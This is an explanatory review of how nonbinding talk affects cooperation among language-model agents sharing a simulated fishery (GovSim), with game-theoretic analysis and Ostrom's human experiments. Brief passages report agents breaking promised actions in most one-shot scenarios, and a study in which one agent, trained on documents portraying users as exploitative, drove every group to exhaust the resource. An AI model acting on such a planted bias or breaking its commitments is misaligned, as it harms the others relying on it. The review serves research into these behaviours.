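# Communication, negotiated quotas and cheap talk among language-model agents in commons dilemmas

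## What is a commons dilemma, and how are language models put in one?

A common-pool resource is one that many users can draw on, and what one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems are the usual examples. These resources are hard to look after because it is difficult to keep users out or hold them to a limit. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) follow the political scientist Elinor Ostrom on this point and describe limits on extraction as sometimes impossible to enforce.

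A commons dilemma is a situation in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, though all lose if everyone does. A fisherman who lands an extra ton keeps all of it, while everyone on the lake loses the fish it would have bred. A commons dilemma is one kind of social dilemma, which *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) defines as individually rational actions that add up to a collectively inefficient outcome. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons, in 1968. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) described communities that had avoided the tragedy through rules they made and monitored themselves.

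Researchers now put language models in the same position. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. An agent, in this work, is a language model plus software that repeatedly prompts it for decisions. Several agents harvest from a shared simulated resource and can talk between harvests. The question is whether talking makes the resource last longer when nothing forces an agent to do what it said it would.

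### The fishery, month by month

Much of this research uses one simulation, GovSim (short for Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its main scenario five agents, named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, fish a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish and starts out full. Every ton caught earns an agent a thousand dollars, and each agent's stated goal is to do as well as possible in the long run. A month goes like this:

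1. Each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, without seeing what the others have chosen.
2. The software hands out all the catches at once. If the five have asked for more than the lake holds, it gives out the fish ton by ton, at random, until none are left.
3. A simulated mayor announces how much each agent caught.
4. The agents discuss whatever they like in a group chat, in ordinary language.
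5. The fish still in the lake double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Otherwise the run stops after twelve months.

Step 4, the discussion phase, is cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged. Kate can promise to take 10 tons and then ask for 30, and the software will give her 30 if there are enough fish. Experimenters can remove this step without changing the rest of the game, as Piatti and colleagues did in one experiment.

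The agents harvest before they talk, so they make their first catch before they have communicated. Discussion therefore cannot help a group that empties the lake in the first month.

The rules the agents read refer to "many months" and never mention twelve, so GovSim mostly avoids the problem of a known last month. If an agent knew which month was the last, it would have no reason to leave any fish in the lake at the end, and the others might anticipate this and start taking more fish earlier.

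Two other scenarios, a pasture that shepherds share and a river that factory owners pollute, use the same arithmetic as the fishery. Instead of tons of fish, they measure hectares of grass and the percentage of clean water.

### How much the group can take

The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest that leaves the stock no smaller at the start of the next round. Piatti and colleagues write it as

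$$f(t) = \max\{x \mid g(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

where $h(t)$ is the stock at the start of month $t$, $x$ is the total catch of all five agents, and $g$ is the growth multiplier. In the fishery $g = 2$. The condition then reads $2(h - x) \ge h$, which comes to $x \le h/2$: the group can take half of what is there. At 100 tons it can take 50, or 10 each. At 80 tons it can take 40, or 8 each.

Harvesting at the threshold holds the stock steady, which is wasteful unless the lake is full. If the lake has fallen to 80 tons and the group takes 40 a month, the stock will stay at 80 indefinitely. If the group takes only 30 for one month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and it can take 50 a month from then on, 10 more than before.

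Here is what happens when all five agents stick to the same catch, starting from a full lake:

| Catch per agent per month | Stock at the start of each month (tons) | Outcome | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tons | 100 | empty in month 1 | 20 tons |
| 15 tons | 100, 50 | empty in month 2 | 25 tons |
| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30 | empty in month 4 | 39 tons |
| 10 tons | 100 every month | lasts all 12 months | 120 tons |

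If the agents divide the whole lake at once, each gets 20 tons. If each takes 10 tons a month, each gets 120 tons over 12 months. If each tries to take 11 tons a month instead, that total falls by about two thirds.

Restraint yields six times as much as emptying the lake, but each of the five can still gain by taking an extra ton. Suppose Kate takes 11 tons from a full lake while the others take 10. That leaves 49 tons, which double to 98. To get the lake back to full, the group has to leave 50 tons in it next month, so it can take 48 instead of 50. If the five share that cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons, so Kate ends up 0.6 tons ahead while the group as a whole loses a ton. All five have the same incentive to take the extra ton, and the 11-ton row of the table shows what happens if they all do.

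Kate profits from the extra ton only because the others bear four fifths of the cost of repairing the lake. If they make her cover the whole cost, she loses money on the extra ton.

### Turning a language model into a fisherman

A language model has no lake, income or memory of earlier months, so Piatti and colleagues supply all of this as text. They adapt "generative agents", a design for simulating characters in everyday life that Joon Sung Park and colleagues published in 2023. Whenever an agent has to act, the software assembles a prompt (the text the model receives) from the rules of the game, the place and date, the agent's dated memories, and a task. For the harvest, the task is to reason step by step and finish with a number of tons. In the discussion, the prompt includes the conversation so far, and the model outputs the agent's next remark, the next speaker, and a yes or no on whether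 the conversation is over.

Next, in the planning step, the software shows the model the full conversation and asks it to write down anything the agent should remember for its plans. The software adds the resulting sentence to the agent's memory. In a further step, called reflection, the model draws general conclusions from several memories at once. One of the memories that Piatti and colleagues print records that the community agreed on a maximum of 10 tons per person. An agreement carries over to the next month only as a line of text in an agent's memory, which the model may or may not act on.

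All five agents in the standard setup run on the same model, so John and Kate differ only in their names and memories. Piatti and colleagues ran each simulation five times, with the model's randomness set to its minimum.

They also say they worded the instructions to avoid nudging the agents towards either cooperation or greed. This seems fair for the harvest, although a goal of long-run income does discourage emptying the lake. It is less true of the conversations, because the rules tell every agent that the monthly conversation is an opportunity to negotiate and to influence what others do next month. The fact that the agents negotiate is therefore not strong evidence that they would think of it on their own.

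### Keeping score

Survival time is how many months the resource lasts, up to a maximum of twelve. Survival rate is the share of runs in which it lasts all twelve. Neither measure shows whether the group used the lake well, because five agents who caught nothing all year would score perfectly on both. Piatti and colleagues therefore also report total catches.

Over-usage should be the share of harvests that exceed the sustainable level, but the published formula counts a harvest as excessive only when one agent's catch is larger than $f(t)$, the threshold for the whole group. Under a literal reading, John could take 50 tons from a full lake, five times his share, without his harvest counting as over-usage.

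The formula was probably meant to compare each catch with one agent's share of the threshold. In the appendix to *Cooperate or Collapse*, a hint for the river scenario gives $f(t)$ as 10 widgets per factory owner, a fifth of the group's 50. A replication by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, also supports this reading. Its GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month and scored 100% over-usage, whereas the formula as written would give 0%.

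The original 2024 percentages don't fit either reading. Agents running on Llama-2-70B also took 20 tons each, and Piatti and colleagues report 59.7%. For Claude 3 Haiku they report 35.71% in every fishery run, but all of those runs ended in the first month, and five agents harvesting once can only produce a multiple of 20%. These figures may still be good enough to compare two conditions scored the same way, but they are poor evidence of how often agents overfished.

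Later researchers have handled this differently. Borah spells out the per-agent version, so that with five agents and a full lake, any catch above 10 tons would count as overuse. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, reads GovSim's formula literally, finds that it flags at most 1.08% of harvests, and instead counts the months in which the group as a whole took too much.

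### From 2024 to now

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues found that most of the models they tested never kept a resource going for twelve months in any run. GPT-4o did best, with a survival rate of 53.3% averaged over the three scenarios. It survived all five runs in the fishery, but only one of five in the pasture and two of five on the river. Its agents in the fishery averaged only about 71 tons each out of a possible 120, because they fished well below the limit.

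Many of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month. Curvo and colleagues saw the same pattern and attribute it mainly to the agents having no chance to talk before the first harvest. That can't fully explain it, since GPT-4o also had no chance to talk and still got through the first month.

Trouble with the arithmetic probably explains much of the early collapse in GovSim. When Piatti and colleagues gave models a harvest decision to make alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than about 30% of the time. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most that everyone could catch without shrinking the stock, lengthened survival by four months on average. In Curvo and colleagues' replication, the same sentence increased GPT-4o-mini's survival from one month to twelve. Piatti and colleagues present the effect as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody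 did that?" kind. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested other versions of the hint and concluded that most of the benefit comes from the number in it. Early collapse is therefore weak evidence of greed, and a group discussion might help a lot even if it only gave everyone the right number.

Newer models need the hint less. DeepSeek-V3 agents survived all of Curvo and colleagues' fishery runs without it, averaging 119.4 tons out of 120. Silverio and colleagues got sustained cooperation from a model with only 14 billion parameters, whereas the 2024 paper had found that only the largest models could sustain cooperation. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size, so this training seems to be part of the explanation.

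But the improvement is uneven. Rehm ran eight models in a version of the fishery with the same 100-ton lake and freedom to talk, but required each agent to obtain 7 tons a month or eventually drop out for good. The lake lasted twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs. It lasted that long in every GPT-5.4 Mini run but in none of Claude Haiku 4.5's, which averaged 2.6 rounds. The 72.5% overstates how well some models did, because a lake with fewer agents is easier to sustain. Mistral Large 3 reached the end in all five of its runs, but with an average of 1.6 agents still fishing. The lake lasted twelve rounds without any agent dropping out in 52.5% of runs.

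Replacing a single member can make a successful group fail. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, ran the game with groups of five Qwen3-32B agents, which normally sustain the resource. They replaced one agent in each group with a copy of the model that they had trained on documents portraying AI users as exploitative. All 15 of these groups exhausted the resource before the twelve months were up. When the replacement had instead been trained on documents about users who help others, 14 of 15 groups lasted all twelve months.

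## Why would talk that binds nobody change how much is taken?

Cheap talk can change what both speaker and listener end up with if the listener acts on it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. Whether the listener should act on a message depends on what the speaker stands to gain from being believed. Farrell and Rabin reject the view of some economists that cheap talk achieves nothing because a speaker who loses nothing by lying has no reason to tell the truth. They also reject the assumption that people who can talk will settle on an outcome that suits everyone.

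When Kate makes a promise in GovSim, the other agents can't check whether she intends to keep it, but they can see whether she did once the catches are next reported.

### Talk about facts

The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). One party knows something and sends a message, and the other chooses an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will at best reveal a range containing the truth, and that the message can carry more information when the two parties' interests are closer.

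This fishing example uses a formula from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024). Suppose only Kate can measure the lake's stock, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 tons. Luke will act on his best estimate of the stock, and Kate would like that estimate to be 5 tons too low so that he fishes a little less. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the error. Kate can't credibly report an exact figure, because Luke would expect her to understate it by 5 tons and add them back, so she would understate it by 10.

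She can credibly give a vaguer report that the stock is below 53 tons, between 53 and 87, or above 87. If the lake holds 95 tons, she wants Luke to guess 90. He guesses 93 if she truthfully says "above 87" and 70 if she says "between 53 and 87". Since 93 is closer to 90, she tells the truth. If she wanted his estimate to be 25 or more tons too low, nothing she said could inform him.

In GovSim nobody has this kind of private knowledge, because the software tells every agent how many fish there are. An agent may still have to work out the sustainability threshold. If Kate explains that the group can take 50 tons because the remaining 50 will double, the others can check her arithmetic against the rules without having to trust her.

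### Talk about plans

A commons dilemma depends mostly on what each agent will do next, and Farrell and Rabin add two tests of whether a message about that is credible. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out when the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Promises fail both tests in the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort in a joint project. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Low effort is Susan's dominant action because she does better by slacking whatever Roberto does. If she promises high effort and Roberto believes her, she still gains by slacking. She also wants him to work hard whatever she plans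 to do herself. Roberto gains by slacking too, even if he trusts her.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, give a formula for this temptation. If $a^{\text{pub}}$ is the full set of announced actions and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, the agent's incentive to break its word is

$$\Gamma_i = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a^{\text{pub}}_{-i}) - u_i(a^{\text{pub}})$$

An agent's gain from breaking its announcement, $\Gamma$, is the most it could get while everyone else does what they announced, minus what it gets by keeping its own announcement. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma announce high effort, each gets 7 by keeping the announcement and 8 by breaking it, so $\Gamma$ is $8 - 7 = 1$. An agreement is self-enforcing if $\Gamma$ is zero for everybody, because then nobody gains by being the only one to break it. Game theorists call such a set of actions a Nash equilibrium.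 In Shi and colleagues' one-shot games, language models broke the announcements the experimenters had assigned them in 56.6% of scenarios.

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) describes a common assumption in political theory, generalised from the prisoner's dilemma, that when the temptation is large, people cannot credibly commit themselves unless an outsider enforces the commitment.

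Talk that binds nobody can change behavior more easily when a game has several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. When both hunt the same animal, neither gains by switching alone, so their problem is to coordinate on stag, which pays both of them more. If Artemis says she will hunt stag and Calliope believes her, both have reason to do it.

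The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that Artemis would say this even if she were planning to catch rabbits, since she gets 8 instead of 7 when Calliope leaves the rabbits to her. The message is self-committing but not self-signaling, and Aumann concluded that Calliope should ignore it. Farrell and Rabin take his objection seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters a good deal.

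Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which players ignore the talk. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Suppose Luke ignores everything Kate writes in the group chat. Her messages can't change his catch, so she may as well write them at random. If she does, he learns nothing from them and is right to ignore them. Neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd when people share a language and have no motive to lie. Language-model agents share a language too, but something close to babbling could still happen among them. A group could hold a friendly conversation about restraint and then harvest as if they had never talked. Theory doesn't rule this out, so an experiment is needed to find out whether it happens.

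### When everyone knows the last month

Repeated interaction can make a promise credible, because an agent that breaks its word this month may be worse off later. This incentive weakens when the agents know which month will be the last.

If the agents know that the fishery closes after month 12, they will empty the lake that month and get 20 tons each if it is full. In month 11, each extra ton Kate takes leaves at most two tons less in the lake for month 12, and her fifth of that loss is at most 0.4 tons. She therefore gains from each extra ton, whatever the others do.

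So all five empty the lake in month 11, even though taking 10 tons each in month 11 and 20 in month 12 would have given them 30 tons each instead of 20. If the lake will be empty after month 11, then month 11 is the last month, and the same reasoning applies to month 10 and every month before it, back to month 1. Game theorists call this backward induction, and say that cooperation unravels. Promises can't stop it, because at every step an agent gains by taking more whether or not the others keep their word.

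Piatti and colleagues never tell GovSim's agents which month is the last. The agents' memories are dated from January 2024, so a model might guess that the run will end in December, but the rules don't confirm this. The unravelling argument therefore does not apply, and restraint in GovSim is not evidence that the agents have failed to reason it through.

The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) mistakenly judged models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma as if they knew which round was last, although the prompts had never disclosed the number of rounds. The models cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15. The corrected version acknowledges that cooperating as long as the other player does can be equilibrium play when nobody knows which round is last.

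Even when models know which round is last, few behave as backward induction requires. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that a prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, so it treated the last round differently but did not apply the same reasoning to round 9. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the final round, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, which fits backward induction, but a model that treated each round as a separate game would do the same.

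*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. Qwen 2.5 models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not cut their contributions in a round announced as the last. If GovSim's designers had announced that the twelfth month would be the last, some models would probably have emptied the lake then, but many would probably not have emptied it at the start.

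### What one broken promise costs

When the game has no known end, whether a promise is worth keeping depends on what the group does after someone breaks it. Suppose all five agents agree to take 10 tons each from a full lake of 100 tons, and Kate takes 20. She is now 10 tons ahead of each of the others, and the 40 tons left in the lake double to 80.

If the group then holds the lake at 80 tons, everyone can take 8 tons a month instead of 10. Kate loses 2 tons a month, which uses up her gain after five months. If the group instead restores the lake at once, it has to leave 50 tons in the water, so it can take only 30 that month, or 6 each, before everyone goes back to 10. Over the month Kate broke her promise and the month the lake recovers, she catches 26 tons, 6 more than if she had kept her promise, and each of the others catches 16, 4 fewer.

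Here are the totals over twelve months for these two responses and two harsher ones. If everybody keeps the agreement, each agent gets 120 tons.

| Response to Kate's 20 tons | Catches after that | Kate's total | Each other agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the lake at 80 tons | 8 each every month | 108 | 98 |
| Restore it at once, sharing the cost | 6 each, then 10 each | 126 | 116 |
| Restore it, with Kate sitting out two months | Kate 0 and 0, the others 7.5 and 12.5, then 10 each | 110 | 120 |
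| Empty it | about 16 each, then nothing | 36 | 26 |

Forgiveness rewards cheating. If Kate takes 20 tons every other month and the group lets the lake recover each time, she ends the year with 156 tons and the others with 96 each. If all five realize this and each take 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake.

Unfortunately, the group has a strong reason to forgive. Once the lake is down to 80 tons, each agent can give up 2 tons by taking 6 instead of 8, then recover them the next month by taking 10 instead of 8. Every month after that, each agent gains another 2 tons. Kate can anticipate this, so a group that does what is best for it after each breach will invite more breaches. To prevent them, talk has to add a threat to respond differently, a norm that makes Kate unwilling to take 20 tons in the first place, or, if she took that much because she misjudged what the lake could bear,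 a shared estimate of the limit.

If the agents agree that everyone will empty the lake the month after anyone exceeds 10 tons, Kate's best way to cheat is to take all 60 tons that the others leave. If each month has probability $p$ of being followed by another, keeping the agreement gives her $10/(1-p)$ tons on average, which is more than 60 when $p$ is above 5/6. An agent that expects more than six months of fishing should therefore keep the agreement.

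The threat is also credible, because if four agents are emptying the lake, the fifth gains nothing by leaving fish in it. So the fishery has at least two equilibria, one where everyone keeps to 10 tons and punishes any breach, and one where everyone takes as much as they can. This makes it more like the stag hunt than the prisoner's dilemma. Other quotas, such as 9 tons each or some unequal shares, can also be self-enforcing, so the agents have something to bargain over too.

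The weak point of a threat in GovSim is that the agents meet again right after the breach. Kate can apologise and propose a fresh start, and the others would rather have 10 tons a month than an empty lake. Theorists have worried that this chance to renegotiate stops threats from being credible and so undermines the original agreement. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) tested this idea with people in a game where cooperation could be an equilibrium if the players understood that cheating would be punished. Credible threats made before play were the most effective messages, and promises also helped. The chance to renegotiate made cooperation more likely, contrary to some of the theory.

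Talk may change how much is taken because talking afterwards lets a group choose a better punishment than emptying the lake. In the third row of the table, Kate loses 10 tons and the others lose nothing. No software makes her sit out, but if the others will empty the lake when she refuses, she can get at most 70 tons by refusing and 110 by accepting.

### Four things talk might do, and how to tell them apart

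Agents might use talk to share information, such as the sustainability threshold, or to make threats, as in the previous example. Talk might also select an equilibrium by giving each agent reason to expect the others to hold back. Finally, it might create an obligation, so that an agent keeps its promise because it made one.

Obligation is the explanation that standard cheap-talk theory leaves out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty as one end of a range and the impossibility of lying as the other. In between, speakers can lie but suffer some penalty for it. In the fishery, the penalty would not have to be large. When the group forgives and shares the repair, Kate's 10 extra tons are worth only 6 tons to her, so she keeps her promise if breaking it bothers her more than losing 6 tons would.

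People seem reluctant to break promises. In an experiment on informal agreements, Krupka, Leider and Jiang found in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms* that most subjects made promises and largely kept them even when this was expensive. It is not known whether language models have a similar reluctance, but their training text contains many examples of people keeping promises, and they could reproduce the pattern.

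The four explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when experimenters take the talk away:

| What talk was doing | Prediction without talk | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Groups that misjudge the limit overfish; groups that know it lose nothing | The limit, printed in every prompt |
| Selecting an equilibrium | Results vary more, with some groups settling into restraint and others into a race | A published quota, or a history of equal catches |
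| Creating an obligation | Catches rise even among agents that know the limit and expect others to respect it | Another way of making a promise |
| Carrying a threat | Small breaches become more common, and groups respond to them inconsistently | A penalty written into the rules |

Other changes to the game would help separate these explanations. Threats should lose their force in an announced last month, because no one can carry them out afterward, while an obligation could still hold. Threats also work only if the group knows who cheated. GovSim lets experimenters hide individual catches, and if talk works mainly through threats, it should do much less good when catches are hidden. If talk only supplies information or picks an equilibrium, experimenters could stop the conversations after a few months without much harm, since the agents would still know how much to take and be in the habit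 of taking that amount.

In GovSim, the conversation opens with the mayor's report of the catches, so an experimenter who removes the whole discussion phase to test the effect of talk may also remove the agents' knowledge of what the others took. *Theory of Scene* (2026) avoids this with a version of the game in which the agents do not talk but still see every past harvest. Using five copies of one model could also hide part of the effect of talk, because agents that reason alike may settle on the same catch without discussing it.

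Messages can also change a language model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with strategy. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten-round games without telling them how many rounds there would be. Exchanging one sentence before each round raised cooperation by 18 to 24 percentage points in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

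Talk also helped in a game called Harmony, where cooperating pays more whatever the other player does. None of the four explanations accounts for much of this benefit, because the prompt already contains the payoffs, there is only one equilibrium, and nobody has a reason to cheat. Without messages, two of the models mostly alternated between the two actions from round to round, and messages made their choices far steadier. So when a group's conversations stop, some of its loss could come from having less text in the prompt to steady its choices. An experimenter could check this by replacing the conversations with irrelevant text of the same length.

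## How much does talk help people who share a resource?

People who share a resource usually do much better when they can talk, even if nothing enforces their promises. The best-known evidence comes from experiments at Indiana University, in which Ostrom and colleagues tested talk alone, fines alone, and the two together. The resource in these experiments resets every round, so overuse only lowers that round's earnings and can't cause a collapse, as it can with the lake in GovSim.

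### The investment task

Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, describes the task. Eight people sit at computer terminals. In each round, each person gets 10 or 25 tokens, depending on the version, and splits them between two markets. A token in the first market always earns 5 cents. The second market is the shared resource, where each token earns less as the group puts more in. The experimenters never mentioned fish or timber, so subjects saw only an investment problem.

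If a subject has $e$ tokens and puts $x_i$ of them into the resource, and the group puts in $X$ altogether, the subject earns this many cents:

$$\pi_i = 5(e - x_i) + \frac{x_i}{X}\left(23X - 0.25X^2\right)$$

The last bracket is the group's total return from the resource, which is divided in proportion to the tokens each person invests there. Each of those tokens would have earned 5 cents in the other market, so the group's net gain from the resource is $18X - 0.25X^2$. Ostrom calls this the net yield. It peaks at 324 cents when the group invests 36 tokens, falls to zero at 72 tokens, and is negative beyond that.

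If everyone cares only about their own money, each person should invest 8 tokens, for a total of 64. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, and it gives the group 128 cents, about 39% of the maximum. In theory, cheap talk shouldn't change the equilibrium.

Groups that could not talk overused the resource, though not quite in the way the theory describes. With 25 tokens each, they averaged 21% of the maximum net yield, which is what a group would get by investing 68 tokens every round. Hardly anyone invested exactly the 8 tokens that the theory predicts. People raised their investments until returns dropped sharply, cut back, and then raised them again. Deadman reproduced this cycle in 1997 with simple programs that followed rules of thumb, so overuse requires neither greed nor much strategic thought.

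### What happened when they talked

In the main talking condition, subjects played ten rounds in silence. Before each later round, they left their terminals, sat facing one another and discussed whatever they liked, then returned to decide privately. After each round they learned the group's total investment but not who had invested what. In another condition, they could talk only once.

*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the average results from the team's 1994 book for the games with 25 tokens each. The third column subtracts what subjects spent on fining each other and what they lost in fines.

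| Condition | Net yield, % of maximum | After fees and fines | Decisions that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% | no agreement |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% | no agreement |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 67% | not given |
| One discussion, then fines the group voted for | 93% | 90% | 4% |

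A single conversation raised the yield by 34 points, and talking before every round added another 18. When each person had 10 tokens, groups that talked repeatedly reached 99% of the maximum yield, compared with 34% for groups that didn't talk.

In another set of games, a group could talk only if its members voluntarily contributed a set sum between them, so each person had a reason to let the others pay. These groups still averaged around 80% of the maximum, compared with 34% for groups that could not talk.

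Ostrom's two summaries of this research give different figures for the 25-token groups. The 1999 article reports -3% without talk and 62% with repeated talk, and the 2002 chapter reports 21% and 73%. Both cite the same book, but the averages may cover different sets of games. Repeated talk raised the figure by more than 50 percentage points in both summaries, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that talk helped.

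Subjects mostly used their conversations to work out how many tokens would earn the group the most, and then how to divide that number among themselves. They reached agreements quickly, although they had no history as a community.

### Why larger endowments made agreements weaker

Ostrom attributes the lower yields in the 25-token games to the greater temptation to cheat. The payoff formula suggests that the damage a cheater could do mattered at least as much.

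The cash incentive to cheat on an agreement was slightly smaller when people had 25 tokens than when they had 10. Suppose a group agrees to invest 36 tokens, with four people putting in 5 and four putting in 4, and one of the people who promised 4 cheats. If she has 10 tokens, her best move is to invest all of them, which earns her 39 cents more than keeping her promise. If she has 25, her best move is to invest 20, which raises her on-screen earnings by 64 cents. But the experimenters paid out only half of the on-screen earnings in the 25-token games, so she takes home 32 cents extra.

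However, the cheat with 25 tokens harms the group much more, reducing its net yield to 80% of the maximum, compared with 97% for the cheat with 10.

People broke agreements more often in the 25-token games, in 13% of decisions compared with 5%. Perhaps they thought in terms of the numbers on the screen. In a group of eight, 13% is about one breach per round. A small group can therefore keep most of its promises and still lose a good part of the resource if each member can take a lot. The fishery in GovSim is closer to the 25-token game in this respect, because one agent can ask for all the fish in the lake.

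### Other experiments on talk

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments comparing groups that can talk with groups that can't, often in simpler games. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, cite a 1995 review by Sally of more than 100 public goods experiments. On average, talk raised cooperation by about 45% in games played once and 40% in repeated games.

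Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation and found an average of $d = 1.01$, which is very large for social psychology. Here $d$ is the difference in average cooperation between people who could talk and people who could not, divided by how much individuals normally vary. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not.

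Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation much more than written messages did. Balliet found an effect size of 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation is normally distributed, the average person who talked face to face cooperated more than about 89% of people who did not communicate, compared with about 68% for the average person who exchanged written messages. Language-model agents exchange text, so the effect for written messages is the fairer benchmark for them.

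Falk and colleagues point out that "communication" in this literature can mean an open conversation, a note, or just a chance to see the other players without exchanging a word. An average over all of these can't predict very precisely what a particular kind of talk will do.

Balliet also found that talk helped more in larger groups. This is a little surprising, since a promise from one person out of twenty guarantees less than a promise from one out of two. Large groups may cooperate so little without talk that they have more to gain from it.

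The 45 estimates showed no statistically detectable difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it. In the Indiana results, however, repeated discussion beat a single discussion by 18 points. Estimates drawn from so many different games could easily miss a difference of that size, and the Indiana team compared the two in the same game. Their comparison is probably the better guide for a resource that gives people strong reasons to cheat.

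### Did they just need the right number?

One simple explanation is that talk helps people understand the game. Working out that 36 tokens is best for the group takes some effort, but when members can talk, only one of them needs to be able to do it.

Ostrom describes a 1995 experiment in which Moir told subjects in a common-pool resource game exactly which joint strategy would earn the group the most. They cut their investments in the next round and then went back to overusing the resource. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found in 1985 that the same kind of announcement did not reduce free riding in a public goods game.

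People who know the best level of use still overuse the resource if they can't talk about it. In GovSim, by contrast, a sentence giving the sustainable catch was enough to save many groups of agents from collapse. One reason may be that the human subjects needed the information less, since Ostrom's had the payoff formula and tables of the results, and had played before. Moir's result doesn't rule out that talk could give useful information to people who understood the game badly.

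### Threats and scoldings

Threats are unlikely to explain why talk helped in the Indiana experiments, at least in the conditions without fines. Subjects saw only the group total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. They could retaliate only by investing more themselves, which would have hurt everybody.

In theory a group could have threatened to do that, much as the fishing agents could threaten to empty the lake after a breach, but Ostrom reports that subjects got angry instead. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". In many cases a remark like this was enough to bring the culprit back to the agreed level, even though the others did not know who it was.

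Scolding can't account for most of the benefit, though. The groups that talked only once had no later meeting in which to scold anyone, yet they gained 34 points, compared with 52 for the groups that talked repeatedly. Scolding could therefore have added at most about 18 points, and some of those probably came from people renewing their promises or correcting a bad plan.

### Promises, or knowing whom to trust

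Ostrom thinks the promises themselves helped because the subjects had internalized a norm of keeping their word. She gives three reasons: most people cut their investments after merely promising to, they were indignant when others did not, and those who cheated tended to stop once the group complained.

But people might also cooperate after a conversation because they have learned something about the others. Suppose Susan is willing to cooperate with anyone who will do the same. If she can't talk to Roberto, she has to guess what he is like. After a five-minute conversation, even one without promises, she may have a good idea, and she can cooperate if he seems trustworthy and protect herself if he doesn't.

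In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) used an experiment to separate three ways in which face-to-face talk might help. It might make people feel closer to each other, let them recognize who is cooperative, or let them make promises they would not want to break. Talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attribute roughly 74% of this increase, or about 41 points, to recognizing cooperative people. That leaves about 15 points for promises, closeness and anything else.

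This is the best evidence here against the view that promises explain most of the effect of talk. It also suggests that group identity, the idea that people cooperate after talking because they have come to think of themselves as a group, explains little. However, He and colleagues studied people assessing a single opponent, where Susan can change how she treats Roberto based on what she learns about him. If she shares a resource with seven others, she can't take less to benefit the five she trusts without also benefiting the two she doesn't. She can only judge whether enough of the group will cooperate to make her own restraint worthwhile. A public agreement might matter more there, because everyone learns from it what the whole group plans to do.

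If talk helps mainly by letting people recognize who is cooperative, it should help less in a group of language-model agents that all run on the same model, because they have no differences in character to discover.

### A model of fair-minded people

Falk and colleagues offer a more formal explanation. They assume that some people are selfish while others dislike unequal outcomes, and write a person's satisfaction as

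$$U_i = \pi_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(\pi_j - \pi_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(\pi_i - \pi_j,\, 0)$$

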